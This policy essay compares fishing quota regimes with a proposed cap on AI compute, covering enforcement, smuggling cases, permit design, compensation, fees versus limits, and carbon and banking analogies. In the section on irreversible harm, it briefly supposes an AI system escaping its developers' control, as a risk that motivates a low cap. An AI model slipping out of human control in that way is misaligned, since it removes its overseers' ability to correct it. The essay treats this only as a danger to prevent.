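| Audits of training records | How much compute a model took | Developers declare it, but checks on those declarations are mostly at the research stage | Reliance on the developer's own records |

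A register of AI chips would be easier to start than a fishing log, because a few factories, most of them owned by the Taiwanese company TSMC, make nearly all the advanced ones. Officials could record each chip's serial number before it was sold. The millions of chips already in use would be harder to trace.

A location check measures how quickly a chip answers a signed message from a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres. A chip in Beijing could not pass as one in Singapore, about 4,500 kilometres away, because its reply to a server there would take at least 45 milliseconds. The check cannot find a disconnected chip, but officials could question the owner of any chip that failed to answer. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025 would require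 exported chips to have some way of verifying their location.

Electricity meters would be most useful for the largest sites. A 100-day run at Anthony Aguirre's proposed limit would need 230,000 H100s. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would use about 320 megawatts, as much as 270,000 American homes. A 100-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use about 3 megawatts, which is easy to miss among ordinary warehouses and offices. A meter also cannot distinguish training from serving customers.

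Officials would need records from inside the data centre to do that. Researchers have proposed that developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so that inspectors can repeat a few randomly chosen steps and check whether the results match. Developers would have to let inspectors examine some of their most valuable secrets, and the method still depends on finding all the chips. Records from the cloud company that rents out the chips would be a second source, unless the company and the developer have the same owner. Google and Meta train models on their own chips, so they would control both sets of records, as Rafael did.

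### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China, and smugglers have shown how people might evade a cap. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its best guess. It also found that the Commerce Department had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

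Some of the methods used to smuggle chips resemble Rafael's. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, some relabelled with a made-up brand. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. According to the indictment, the company set up thousands of dummy servers for inspectors to count. A register would not have exposed this unless inspectors had also checked that the machines worked.

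Renting chips abroad avoids the need to smuggle them. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and trained models there on about 300 rented servers. Neither a chip register nor a location check would have caught this, because the servers were where they were supposed to be.

The US licensing rule of November 2026 for data centres that serve Chinese companies is meant to close this gap. Unnamed sources told *The Business Times* that month that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to such data centres. Officials will depend on data-centre operators to identify their customers, and a customer can hide behind a company registered elsewhere. It is too early to say how well the rule works.

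A developer could divide its work among several data centres or companies so that each part stays below a legal threshold. To prevent this, officials would have to add up the compute that related companies use, wherever they use it. Compared with export controls, which apply mainly to one country's companies, a worldwide cap would leave fewer places to rent compute but give more companies a reason to cheat.

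### Few sites, but one breach may matter more

The largest data centres are far easier to monitor than a fishing fleet. A few dozen sites could hold most of the world's most powerful clusters, and satellite images can show them under construction. A large training run also involves many engineers, any of whom might report a violation, while a crew of five can throw cod overboard unobserved. California's law on frontier developers already protects some whistleblowers.

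Inspections would also cost little compared with the value of the permits. If each inspector cost $300,000 a year, 1,000 would cost $300 million, less than half of 1% of the $70 billion a year that permits for 10 million H100-equivalents were worth in the earlier example. A government that auctioned the permits could use the proceeds to pay for inspections, while one that gave them away could charge the holders, as British Columbia does.

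A fishery regulator can tolerate some cheating. If boats take 5% too much fish this year, officials can lower next year's limit. New Zealand already sets aside part of each limit to account for illegal catches. A compute cap meant to prevent dangerous AI might fail because of one hidden training run. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of completing one undetected, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Randomly checking a tenth of the records would be too weak for such a cap, but it might be enough for one meant to save electricity.

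Penalties would also have to be much larger. Suppose a company expects to gain $10 billion from an illegal training run and faces a 45% chance of being caught and punished. If it cared only about money, only a penalty above about $22 billion would deter it. The European Union can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

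The threat of losing permits could deter cheating more than any fine. In the earlier example, a company with a tenth of the permanent permits would own an asset worth $77 billion, and a 45% chance of losing it would outweigh the $10 billion gain from cheating. With one-year permits, the company would have only about $7 billion at stake. Short permits limit windfalls but leave less to confiscate, so a government that used them might need to collect a large deposit from each developer. It would also have to be willing to keep a cheater's deposit, even if that ruined a company millions of people relied on.

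## Can a government tighten or take back quotas it has given?

A secure right encourages its owner to invest and to accept a smaller catch now in return for more fish later. It also makes mistakes hard to correct. A government that has promised too much has to pay the owners, cut their rights without payment, or leave the limit too high, and New Zealand did all three within five years.

### New Zealand's fixed tonnes

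In 1986 New Zealand issued quota as fixed weights of fish that owners could catch every year forever. Officials thought this would give the industry certainty. They also expected catch limits to rise, which would let the government sell the extra quota. If a limit had to fall, the government would buy quota back at the market price.

New Zealand had to start by buying back claims, because owners' catch records entitled them to more fish than the new limits allowed. *ITQs in New Zealand* (Mace and Sissenwine, 1992) reports that the buyback described earlier cost NZ$42.4 million for 15,700 tonnes. The government cut owners' claims by another 9,500 tonnes without paying cash. Some of the money probably bought fish that nobody would have caught, since snapper fishermen had claims to 12,200 tonnes but had landed only 8,600 tonnes the year before.

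Over the next three years the government sold or leased 145,700 tonnes of quota for NZ$84.2 million. Most of it was for hoki, a deep-water fish, and the sonar survey that helped justify the higher hoki limit had grossly overestimated the stock. Scientists then found that orange roughy, another deep-water species, lived longer and bred more slowly than they had assumed. The catch limit for the largest orange roughy stock was three times the most optimistic estimate of what it could sustain.

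The government had charged about NZ$3,000 for each tonne of orange roughy quota. At that price, buying back enough quota to cut the largest stock's limit from 32,800 tonnes to 8,000 would have cost about NZ$74 million. Mace and Sissenwine estimated the cost of all the necessary orange roughy cuts at NZ$60–150 million. Early plans had included a fund for buying back quota, paid for by quota sales and yearly fees on quota, and one published account described the fund as if it existed. But the government had spent the money on other things. According to Boldt, a former official later told the High Court that there was "no political will to absorb the cost".

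In April 1990 the government therefore switched to quotas set as percentages of the catch limit, so that owners bore any cut and received any increase free. To win the industry's consent, ministers froze the yearly fees for five years and promised to return the money as compensation for cuts. But most of the fees came from the species that needed the largest cuts. If hoki and orange roughy accounted for NZ$10 million of NZ$20 million in fees, halving their limits would shrink the compensation pool to NZ$15 million just as owners' losses grew. The industry sued for NZ$150 million and settled out of court.

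Setting quotas as percentages of the catch limit made large cuts possible. Within 20 months the limit for one orange roughy stock fell from 12,000 tonnes to 1,900, and the hoki limit fell from 250,000 to 200,000. The limit for the largest orange roughy stock fell only from 32,800 to 23,800 tonnes, although scientists estimated the sustainable catch at 7,000–9,000. Companies opposed further cuts, and the government postponed them.

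Setting quotas as percentages also stopped the total from drifting upwards. When quotas were fixed in tonnes, owners who won appeals received extra quota, and by 1989 a quarter of the science-based limits were more than 10% above their official level. Officials can now change a limit within months. For example, Fisheries New Zealand's *Review of sustainability measures for spiny rock lobster* (2025) opened in mid-December for limits starting the following April.

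### What owners legally hold

American law gives quota owners the least protection. The U.S. Code's *Limited access privilege programs* lets the government revoke, limit or modify their permits "at any time" without compensation. Quota from schemes created since 2007 lasts at most ten years, but the government must renew any that it hasn't revoked or changed. Under Icelandic law, too, quota is not ownership, and the fish stocks are common property. But quota there has no end date, and owners sell and mortgage it much as they would a house.

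In England, a court decided whether the government could take back quota. Larger boats there hold quota units based on their catches in the mid-1990s. In 2012 the government decided to move some units to boats under 10 metres long. From each group of owners, it took 80% of the smallest amount of quota the group had left unused in any year from 2007 to 2010. A group that had left 200, 150, 180 and 160 tonnes unused would lose units equivalent to 120 tonnes. After appeals, the transfer came to 7,901 units, or 0.1% of the British total.

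The owners' associations sued, arguing that the government had promised for years that unused quota was safe. In the 2013 judgment, published by The National Archives, the judge found that the units were "possessions" under European human rights law because owners traded them, banks accepted them as security, and the tax authorities taxed the profits from selling them. He still allowed the transfer without compensation, because quota that nobody had caught, swapped or leased in four years had no market value.

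This reasoning suggests that the government might have to pay for quota that boats do use. But Pew Charitable Trusts' *Legal Briefing Note on the Distribution of UK Quota* concludes that a claim would probably fail, because the licence to which quota is attached lasts for two years at most.

The owners lost in court, but officials had put the transfer on hold until the ruling, which came 17 months after the announcement, according to the minister's statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th July 2013* (2013).

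### How often have governments taken rights back?

Governments have rarely cancelled quota for reasons of policy, even where the law allows it. Iceland's left-wing coalition promised in 2009 to recall all quota at 5% a year, but dropped the plan and raised fishing fees instead. The Faroe Islands gave ten years' notice that every fishing licence would end in January 2018. The reform that followed auctioned only part of the quota, and the auctions did not last.

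More often, a government leaves each owner's percentage alone and shrinks the amount it applies to. In 2022 American officials cut the commercial fleet's part of the red grouper catch in the Gulf of Mexico from 76% to 59.3% and gave the difference to recreational fishing, which reduced the catch allotted to each commercial quota share by 22%.

Chile did the same on a larger scale. In June 2025, before the industrial companies' 20-year licences expired, Congress changed how catches are divided between industrial and small-scale boats. Small-scale boats now get 90% of the common sardine catch off central and southern Chile, for instance. Industrial licence holders keep their proportions of industry's part, according to Semanario Local. If that part falls from 20% to 10% of a catch, the share of a company that holds 30% of it falls from 6% of the whole catch to 3%, even though its licence is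 unchanged.

A legal report described by Mediabanco argued that this breached the licence holders' constitutional guarantees, but Congress passed the law anyway. Small-scale fishermen's groups complained that the law still favoured industry, according to Terram's *Balance Ambiental 2025*. The government has since withdrawn a broader fishing bill. Subpesca, the fisheries undersecretariat, warned that the bill's mix of short auctions and licences with different end dates could create uncertainty, and noted that changes to the part of the quota based on catch history would begin only in 2033.

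A gentler method is to protect existing amounts and redivide only the growth. Chile's *Ley 21752* (Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile, 2025) gives small-scale boats all of the common hake quota above 35,020 tonnes until they have half of the total. American officials did something similar when dividing summer flounder among the Atlantic states. Each state keeps its 1993 share of the first 9.55 million pounds, and most of the states split the rest evenly (HunterMaclean, 2023). New York gets about 7% of the first part and 12% of the surplus, so with a limit of 15 million pounds it would receive about 1.32 million pounds instead of 1.05 million. New York sued for a larger share because the fish had moved north towards its shores, but it lost.

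The US Congress found it easier to stop new schemes than to undo old ones. Its moratorium on new individual quotas ran from 1996 to 2002, but the existing clam and halibut schemes continued. During the moratorium, the National Research Council's *Sharing the Fish* (1999) studied those schemes for Congress. Officials had already approved quotas for Gulf red snapper before the moratorium, but the fishermen there had to wait until 2007 to get them.

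### Lobbying over the limit

In theory, quota owners favour low limits when a stock is in trouble. NZ RLIC's *Quota Management System (QMS)*, a page from New Zealand's rock lobster industry, makes this argument and says lobsters have become much more abundant since quotas began in 1990. Owners of hoki quota agreed in 2018 to leave 20,000 tonnes uncaught, a year before the government cut the limit.

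Whether a quota owner gains from a cut depends on how fast the fish grow. Orange roughy can sustain a yearly catch of only about 1.5–2.5% of the original stock. An owner who leaves $1,000 of roughy in the sea might get $20 of extra fish a year, while catching it now and investing the money at 10% would bring in $100. Roughy also gather in dense groups, so boats can find them cheaply even when few are left. A permanent right therefore gave companies little reason to accept cuts, and they fought them.

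Quota owners lobby over how catch limits are set as well as how high they are. In February 2024 New Zealand's fisheries minister set up a forum with the seafood industry to identify barriers to growth. Its discussions informed proposals to make catch-limit decisions faster and more certain, according to Fisheries New Zealand (2025). Others on the opposite side have gone to court. *Crayfish in Court* (Tukaki, 2026) reports that the Court of Appeal heard a case that September about how the government must justify its limits for Northland crayfish.

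Quota owners object most strongly when a cut benefits someone else. When New Zealand considered cutting the commercial limit for a snapper stock by a larger percentage than the recreational allowance, the fishing company Sanford called this reallocation and said it raised the issue of compensation, according to a document published by option4, a recreational fishing group. Sanford's objection suggests that a government should keep cuts made for conservation separate from decisions about who gets the fish.

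Owners of compute permits would also lobby both to raise and to lower the cap. A developer short of chips would want a higher cap, while a company that mainly rented out permits might want a lower one, since a 10% cut in permits would raise its income if the permit price rose by more than about 11%.

### Changing a compute cap within months

A compute cap might have to fall much faster than any fishing limit, by at least 60% a year just to offset better algorithms. A newly discovered danger might require a cut within weeks.

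Suppose a country caps AI chips at 10 million H100-equivalents, and a firm holds permits for 100,000 of them. The firm has spent $3 billion on chips and buildings that should last five years. It borrowed $2.4 billion of this at 8% and repays about $600 million a year. It rents out each chip for $2 an hour and spends 30 cents an hour running it, which leaves about $1.49 billion a year before loan repayments. After one year, the government cuts the cap to 4 million.

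| Type of permit | Chips the firm may run | Firm receives | Total cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount, bought back at the market price | 40,000, if it sells 60,000 permits | $4.6 billion | $462 billion |
| Percentage of the cap | 40,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| One-year permit | 100,000 until it expires, then what it wins at auction | Nothing | Nothing |
| Percentage, with compensation at a preset price | 40,000 | $1.4 billion | $144 billion |

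The market price here is $77,000 a permit, as in the earlier example where buyers trusted the cap to last. The preset price is $24,000, which is the part of the $30,000 cost of each chip and its building that the firm has not yet written off.

Fixed amounts would protect the firm and its bank completely, but the government would have to buy back quotas to lower the cap. New Zealand had this problem with orange roughy, and it would be far larger with compute. The price would probably rise as the government bought, and the cap would stay too high until the government found the money.

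If quotas are percentages of the cap, the government can tighten them at once. A 60% cut would reduce the firm's income to about $596 million, roughly $5 million short of its loan payments. A small rise in the rental price would cover the gap, and scarcity would probably cause one unless customers could rent chips abroad. A second 60% cut would leave the firm with 16,000 chips, and it would then have to rent each one for about $4.60 an hour to repay the loan. Banks that foresaw this would lend less or charge more interest, so developers would build fewer data centres, though people who want to slow AI might not mind that.

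If permits expire, the speed of a cut depends on how long they last. When five-year permits expire evenly over time, a fifth of them end each year, so a 60% cut takes three years. With one-year permits, it takes about seven months. The firm would probably win many of the new permits, because it already has the chips. It could bid up to $14,900 a year for each permit and still cover its running costs, while a newcomer that had to buy chips could bid only about $7,000. But if competition from other owners of idle chips pushed the firm's bid up to $14,900, it would have nothing left to pay the bank.

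If the government compensated the firm at a preset price, the firm could repay most of the $2 billion it still owed, but it would not be paid for the scarcity that the cap had created. The $144 billion would use up about two years of auction revenue, at $70 billion a year, so the government would have to save the money in advance, which New Zealand never did. The government could reduce the bill by publishing a schedule of expected cuts, which banks could plan for, and compensating firms only for cuts beyond the schedule.

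### Could compensation claims stop a cut?

A legislature can prevent most claims over the permits by stating in the law that they are not property and that the government may limit or end them. The American law on sulphur dioxide allowances, which power stations have traded since the 1990s, does this, and a compute law could use the same wording. The chips and buildings would still be property, and their owners could argue that a severe cut had made that property worthless.

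Compensation claims can be expensive without stopping the policy. After Germany sped up the closure of its nuclear power stations in 2011, its constitutional court ruled that the owners were entitled to some compensation. The government agreed in 2021 to pay about €2.4 billion, and the last stations closed in 2023.

Delay might do more harm than the payments. If a lawsuit froze a compute cap for 17 months, as one froze the English quota transfer, algorithmic progress of 2.5 to 3 times a year would leave the cap 3.7 to 4.7 times too loose. The law could avoid this by letting each cut take effect immediately while the courts decide only how much money, if any, the government owes.

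Even if a law rules out damages for lost quota, separate agreements can still expose the government to claims. New Zealand's fisheries law bars damages when the government takes quota to honour its old promises of free fish, but that did not prevent the 2025 ruling in favour of Māori quota owners. Jackson (2026), in *A Breach of the Fisheries Settlement*, says the ruling could lead to significant compensation, though the government has appealed. Investment treaties create a similar risk for compute caps, because some let foreign investors seek damages from an international tribunal regardless of national permit law. A government that expected to tighten its cap would need to check those treaties and avoid promising data-centre investors a fixed amount of compute in return for building.

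## How does compute differ from fish?

Wild fish breed on their own and nobody owns them until someone catches them, whereas factories make chips and the companies that run them have already paid for them. Because of this and several other differences, some findings about fishing quotas apply to compute much better than others, and carbon markets or banking rules are closer models for some purposes.

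### Chips are manufactured and already owned

A catch limit can make fishermen richer because each boat's catch leaves fewer fish for the others, and because a stock that recovers can support bigger catches. By contrast, using one chip does not make other chips less productive, and leaving chips idle does not produce more of them. Some spending on AI may be wasteful rivalry, since several companies train similar models to win the same customers, but those customers benefit from the competition. A compute cap therefore causes an economic loss that only the harm it prevents can justify.

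Companies also have a stronger claim to their chips than fishermen had to the fish. Icelandic law describes the fish as the nation's common property, so a catch limit restricted what boat owners could take from a public stock. A government that made a company switch off 60,000 of its 100,000 chips would be restricting the use of machines the company had bought. This strengthens the case for compensation, or for some free permits at the start, and weakens the argument that the public should charge for permits because it owns the resource. The public still has a claim to the permit revenue, because permits have a price only because the government limits their number. A government could therefore pay companies for idle chips and still sell the permits.

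Manufacturing makes a cap easier to phase in. If chips last five years and their owners bought them at a steady rate, a government that blocked replacements would shrink the stock by a fifth of its original size each year without switching off any working machines.

### Who gains from restraint?

Supporters of ITQs often say that ownership turns fishermen into stewards of the fish, but this argument already fails for slow-growing fish such as orange roughy. The reasoning is that an owner with 10% of the quota bears 10% of the lost catch when the government cuts the limit and receives 10% of the extra catch when the stock recovers, so he profits from the cut if the fleet does.

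With compute, the incentive for permit holders to support a lower cap fails more fundamentally, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a cut in the cap would cost AI companies $50 billion in total and lower the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. That reduction in risk is worth $100 billion to the world, twice what the cut would cost. A company with 10% of the permits would lose $5 billion. If its owners held 1% of everything the catastrophe would destroy, they would gain only $1 billion from the lower risk, so they would be better off lobbying against the cut.

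The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (act65, 2025) ranks each rival's outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). At first, a country that overfishes while others hold back gets a 4, and a country that holds back along with the others gets a 3, so everyone is tempted to overfish. As the stock shrinks, the gain from overfishing falls, until holding back together ranks 4. In a race to build the most powerful AI, the temptation may never shrink, because a lead does not run out with use, the race might have only one round, and rivals can't easily see each other's safety lapses.

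These rankings are assumptions, and the post includes the main objection to them. If a racer would probably lose control of what it built, winning would not benefit the winner, and both sides would do better to stop. Fishing nations can see the need for restraint when catches fall, but AI rivals would need to be convinced by evidence before the damage happened.

### Sharing a total between countries

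Fishing nations have also been slower to cooperate than those rankings suggest. Most of the quota schemes in this history cover fish in one country's waters, where a single government can set the limit and punish cheats. The largest AI developers answer to different governments, so a fish stock that several countries share is a closer precedent.

Six coastal claimants have long disputed rights to north-east Atlantic mackerel: Iceland, the Faroe Islands, Norway, the United Kingdom, Greenland and the European Union (Jonassen 2026, *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*). They accept that a total limit should follow scientific advice, but without agreed shares each sets its own quota, according to *North East Atlantic quota sharing agreement in urgent need* from the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable fisheries. The table uses figures from the Icelandic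 Marine and Freshwater Research Institute's *Mackerel Scomber scombrus* (2025).

| Year | Scientists' advice (tonnes) | Sum of national quotas | Catch | Catch above advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 572,000 | 885,000 | 877,000 | 53% |
| 2018 | 551,000 | 998,000 | 1,023,000 | 86% |
| 2020 | 922,000 | 1,091,000 | 1,040,000 | 13% |
| 2023 | 782,000 | 1,188,000 | 1,056,000 | 35% |

Catches have averaged 39% above the advice since 2010 because the national quotas added up to too much. Total catches stayed close to the sum of those quotas or below it, so better policing at sea would not have solved the problem.

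In December 2025, four of the six parties reached a mackerel deal that runs through 2028. According to the UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025), Norway, the United Kingdom, Iceland and the Faroe Islands set a total catch of 299,010 tonnes for 2026 and gave themselves 79.45% of it. They noted "with regret" that the six could not all agree. FiskerForum reports that the deal adjusted some shares to bring Iceland in and lets Iceland and the Faroes catch part of their mackerel in Norwegian waters.

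A generous total also made agreement easier. From 2021 to 2024, Iceland set its own quota at 16–19% of the catch that scientists advised. Its share under the deal, after swaps with the others, is only 10.5%. But the deal set the 2026 total at 299,010 tonnes, while scientists had advised 174,357 tonnes, so Iceland's share is about 31,400 tonnes, or 18% of the advised catch. Iceland could accept a much smaller percentage because the negotiators had raised the total.

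The European Union complained that nobody had consulted it and that the total was 72% above the scientific advice, according to The Brussels Times' *EU angry over Atlantic mackerel fishing quotas set without it*. The four countries' own shares came to about 237,600 tonnes, 36% more than scientists advised for everyone. Russia, which is not one of the six, set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes. Together, these quotas exceeded the 299,010-tonne total, without counting any catch by the European Union or Greenland.

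In August 2026 the region's fisheries commission capped Russia's mackerel catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes. The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026) reports that other members may not refuel Russian boats carrying mackerel above that limit or take fish from them at sea.

Tuna has the same problem as mackerel. Bylett (2026) reports in *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation* that countries fishing for Atlantic yellowfin tuna failed again in November to agree on how to divide a catch limit that they have exceeded for 12 years. The Pacific countries that sell tuna fishing days to foreign fleets did agree on shares, but they make their money from those sales, so they all benefit when days are scarce.

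The United States and China hold most of the computing power in the largest AI systems, so an agreement between those two governments could cover more of the total than four governments have managed to cover with mackerel. They would also have more leverage over outsiders than a ban on refuelling gives fishing nations, because few factories make advanced chips. But the stakes are higher. When Iceland overfishes, Norway loses some mackerel, whereas a country that falls behind in AI may fear for its security. Negotiators would also be tempted to raise the cap until everyone could accept their share, as the mackerel countries did.

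### Damage that cannot be undone

The mackerel are still there despite those 15 years of overfishing. In 2025 the stock was below the level at which scientists expect it to have trouble reproducing. A year later they estimated it at 3.2 million tonnes and doubled their recommended catch, to 352,938 tonnes for 2027, according to *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026). That would still cut catches by 11%, *Maquereau : les scientifiques recommandent une baisse des captures de 11% dans l'Atlantique* (Lecourrier.vn, 2026) reports, which implies that boats were on course to land almost 400,000 tonnes in 2026, more than twice the recommended amount for that year. Overfishing can do lasting damage. Canada closed the main cod fishery off Newfoundland in 1992, and the stock took decades to recover even partly. But that collapse built up over years, and governments had time to act.

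Some harms from AI would also build up visibly. If data centres used too much electricity, or one company gained too much of the market, a government could tighten its rules the next year, as a fisheries minister does. Other feared harms might be irreversible, such as an engineered disease made with AI's help, or an AI system that its developers could no longer control. To prevent those, a government would have to start with a low cap and raise it as evidence of safety came in, because tightening a loose cap after the damage would be too late. Starting low would also avoid the fights over compensation that follow cuts. But too tight a cap can do irreversible harm too, for instance to patients who die waiting for a drug that AI would have helped to find.

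### A limit or a fee?

A government that wants less of something can limit it or charge a fee for it. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which is better when officials are unsure of the costs. If they knew everything, they could set a fee that led companies to the same amount as any given limit. If they misjudge the costs, a limit still fixes the amount, while a fee lets it vary.

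Let q be the size of the cut in compute, C(q) the profit that companies lose from it, and B(q) the harm it prevents. Weitzman's measure of how much better a fee does than a limit is approximately

Δ = σ²B″ ÷ (2C″²) + σ² ÷ (2C″).

C″ is how fast the cost of cutting one more unit of compute rises as the cut gets deeper. B″ is how fast the benefit of cutting one more unit changes, and it is negative because the most dangerous compute is cut first. σ² is the variance of officials' error about the cost of the last unit cut. Δ is positive, and a fee is better than a limit, when C″ is larger than the size of B″, meaning that the cost of cutting one more unit changes faster than the benefit. Officials should use a limit when the benefit changes faster.

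Suppose companies would run 20 million chips if unregulated, and the government wants 10 million. Officials expect the yearly cost of switching off one more chip to rise by $1,000 for every million chips cut, so the last chip switched off would cost its owner $10,000 a year. They can limit the number of chips to 10 million or charge $10,000 a year for each chip. Their cost estimate is equally likely to be $3,000 a chip too low or too high. The harm from one more chip falls by $3,000 for every million chips cut in the steep case and by $200 in the flat case.

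| | Cutting costs $3,000 more than expected | Cutting costs $3,000 less than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Chips running under the limit | 10 million | 10 million |
| Chips running under the fee | 13 million | 7 million |
| Profit lost under the fee, compared with the limit | $34.5 billion less | $25.5 billion more |
| Harm under the fee, steep case | $43.5 billion more | $16.5 billion less |
| Harm under the fee, flat case | $30.9 billion more | $29.1 billion less |
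| Net result of choosing the fee, steep case | $9 billion worse | $9 billion worse |
| Net result of choosing the fee, flat case | $3.6 billion better | $3.6 billion better |

The formula gives the same answers. Here σ² ÷ (2C″²) is 4.5, and multiplying it by B″ + C″ gives −$9 billion in the steep case and +$3.6 billion in the flat case. The gap grows with the square of officials' error, so doubling the error would make the wrong choice four times as costly.

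Weitzman's example of a steep curve is the amount of pollution that just makes a river unfit for swimming. The danger from AI might also jump beyond some amount of compute, but that does not necessarily make AI the steep case, because officials would not know where the jump was. If the jump were equally likely to be anywhere between 5 million and 25 million chips, each extra million in that range would add the same one-in-twenty chance of crossing it. The expected harm would then rise in a straight line, which favours a fee.

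Another part of Weitzman's analysis favors a limit. Uncertainty about the harm affects the choice only if it is linked to uncertainty about the cost, and for AI the two probably are linked. If a new technique made compute far more productive, cutting compute would cost companies more, and the models they trained with it might be more dangerous. Under a fee, companies would then run more chips just when those chips might do the most harm. In the flat case, if the harm were $3,000 a chip higher when the cost was high and $3,000 lower when the cost was low, the fee would go from $3.6 billion better than the limit to $5.4 billion worse. Weitzman also thought that cautious planners would often prefer limits, because a badly chosen fee can lead to very bad mistakes.

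Weitzman reached the opposite conclusion for fish. *Landing Fees vs Harvest Quotas with Uncertain Fish Stocks* (2002) compared a fee on each fish landed with a total quota, when regulators must set either one before they know how many young fish will join the stock. The fee worked better because fish become more expensive to catch as they become scarcer.

Suppose fish sell for $2,000 a tonne, and catching a tonne costs $100 million divided by the number of tonnes left in the sea. Officials want to leave 80,000 tonnes, at which point catching one more costs $1,250. A fee of $750 a tonne makes boats stop there. If the season starts with 120,000 tonnes they catch 40,000, and if it starts with 100,000 they catch 20,000. If officials don't know the starting stock and set a quota of 30,000 tonnes, halfway between, boats would leave 90,000 in the first case and 70,000 in the second.

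Even for fish, whether fees or quotas work better depends on what is uncertain. In *Landing Fees Versus Fish Quotas*, Hannesson and Kennedy (2003) used simulations to show that quotas could do better than fees when the price or availability of fish was unpredictable. In the example above, if the price rose to $2,500, boats paying the same fee would fish the stock down to about 57,000 tonnes.

Compute has no equivalent of a shrinking fish stock to make companies slow down as the danger grows. A chip uses the same electricity whether or not the resulting model is safe. Companies also know less about the level of danger than skippers know about how hard the fish are to find, and the price of AI services is very hard to predict. The 2002 result therefore gives little support to a fee on compute, and the 1974 formula is the better guide.

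### Carbon markets and bank rules

Compute is more like carbon than fish in several ways. Polluters own their factories, gain little from their own restraint, and do damage across borders. The European carbon market has reduced emissions without making anyone a steward, although wind and solar subsidies also helped. Christoph argues that compute is easier to regulate than carbon because cloud companies already meter and bill for it.

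Trading carbon permits doesn't change the total harm, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. Trading compute could change it, since a FLOP may do no harm at all, or may do more harm when a careless developer uses it than when a careful one does. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, which extends Weitzman's 1974 analysis to tradable permits, shows that fixed limits can work better than tradable ones when the things being regulated are not perfect substitutes. This strengthens the case for a separate limit on each model.

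The theory of pollution permits supports letting polluters save permits for later years when pollution accumulates slowly, as carbon dioxide does. Saving compute permits would be riskier, because a developer that saved permits for 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP each year could use five years' worth in a single run of 10²⁸ FLOP.

Christoph also mentions banking, where regulators face similar problems of measurement, gaming and enforcement. Capital rules make a bank fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, so that the shareholders take the first losses. The first international rules, in 1988, required capital equal to 8% of a bank's loans after weighting them for risk. A $100 million loan to a company counted in full and needed $8 million of capital, while $100 million of ordinary mortgages counted at half and needed $4 million. Christoph's risk multiplier would work much the same way.

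Banks learned to look for assets whose risk weights were too low. Before the 2008 crisis, many held mortgage securities that rating agencies had graded as very safe. These securities required at most $1.6 million of capital per $100 million held, and the banks lost heavily on them. AI developers would have the same reason to look for lenient evaluators. After the crisis, regulators added a simpler rule that ignores risk weights and requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposure. A compute law could also add a plain limit in FLOP that no safety score could loosen.

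Capital rules for AI developers could also partly substitute for stewardship, since a developer with its own money at stake has a reason to be careful. But a company worth $500 billion can't cover a $100 trillion loss. Bank capital rules don't cap the world's lending, so countries only had to agree on a minimum standard, not divide a total among themselves. A limit on each model would work the same way, so countries might accept it more readily than national shares of the world's compute.

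### Should governments cap compute at all?

People use compute to design drugs, translate documents and forecast the weather, as well as to train frontier models. A cap on all compute would restrict useful work unrelated to the danger. Someone who can't buy halibut can buy another fish, but much of this work has no good substitute for compute.

Compute may also be a poor measure of danger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes this case against laws that apply to any model above a certain amount of training compute. Its main example is OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that got better answers by using more compute on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly used too little training compute to fall under a bill that California was considering that year.

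Training compute is also becoming harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a run that fails and restarts should count twice, and what happens when a model keeps learning after release. A developer might also use a powerful model to invent a better algorithm, then use that algorithm to train an equally powerful model with compute below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the few companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research or compute each year, and look at everything those companies do.

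*The Role of Compute Thresholds* recommends compute only as a filter. It defends that use on the grounds that officials can count compute objectively and check it after training, and that a threshold spares universities and small companies. Banning or rationing compute needs a stronger reason. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan's alternative might use compute to decide which companies to regulate.

Their objections apply most strongly to a limit on training compute. A cap on the total number of chips would also restrict the compute that a model like o1 uses to generate reasoning before it answers, because the cap counts every chip regardless of its use. But it would also restrict hospitals and weather forecasters unless the government exempted them, and developers would then try to qualify for the exemptions.

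A cap could also let companies stockpile chips they aren't allowed to use. If the cap collapsed, companies could switch them all on, and AI might then improve faster than anyone could manage. Plan A would deal with this by letting rivals destroy the data centres built under the agreement. Limiting how many chips factories make would prevent most of the problem.

Whether a cap is worth having depends mainly on how much danger it would prevent. In the example with 20 million chips, halving that number costs companies about $50 billion a year. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the cap would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of one by 0.05 percentage points. If AI's customers also lost four times as much as the companies did, the cap would have to lower the chance by 0.25 points. Nobody can measure such small changes in risk, so people's views of a cap mostly depend on how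 soon they think AI will become dangerous. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence is probably coming soon and wants people to take Plan A seriously, but says that anyone who disagrees about the timing should oppose it.
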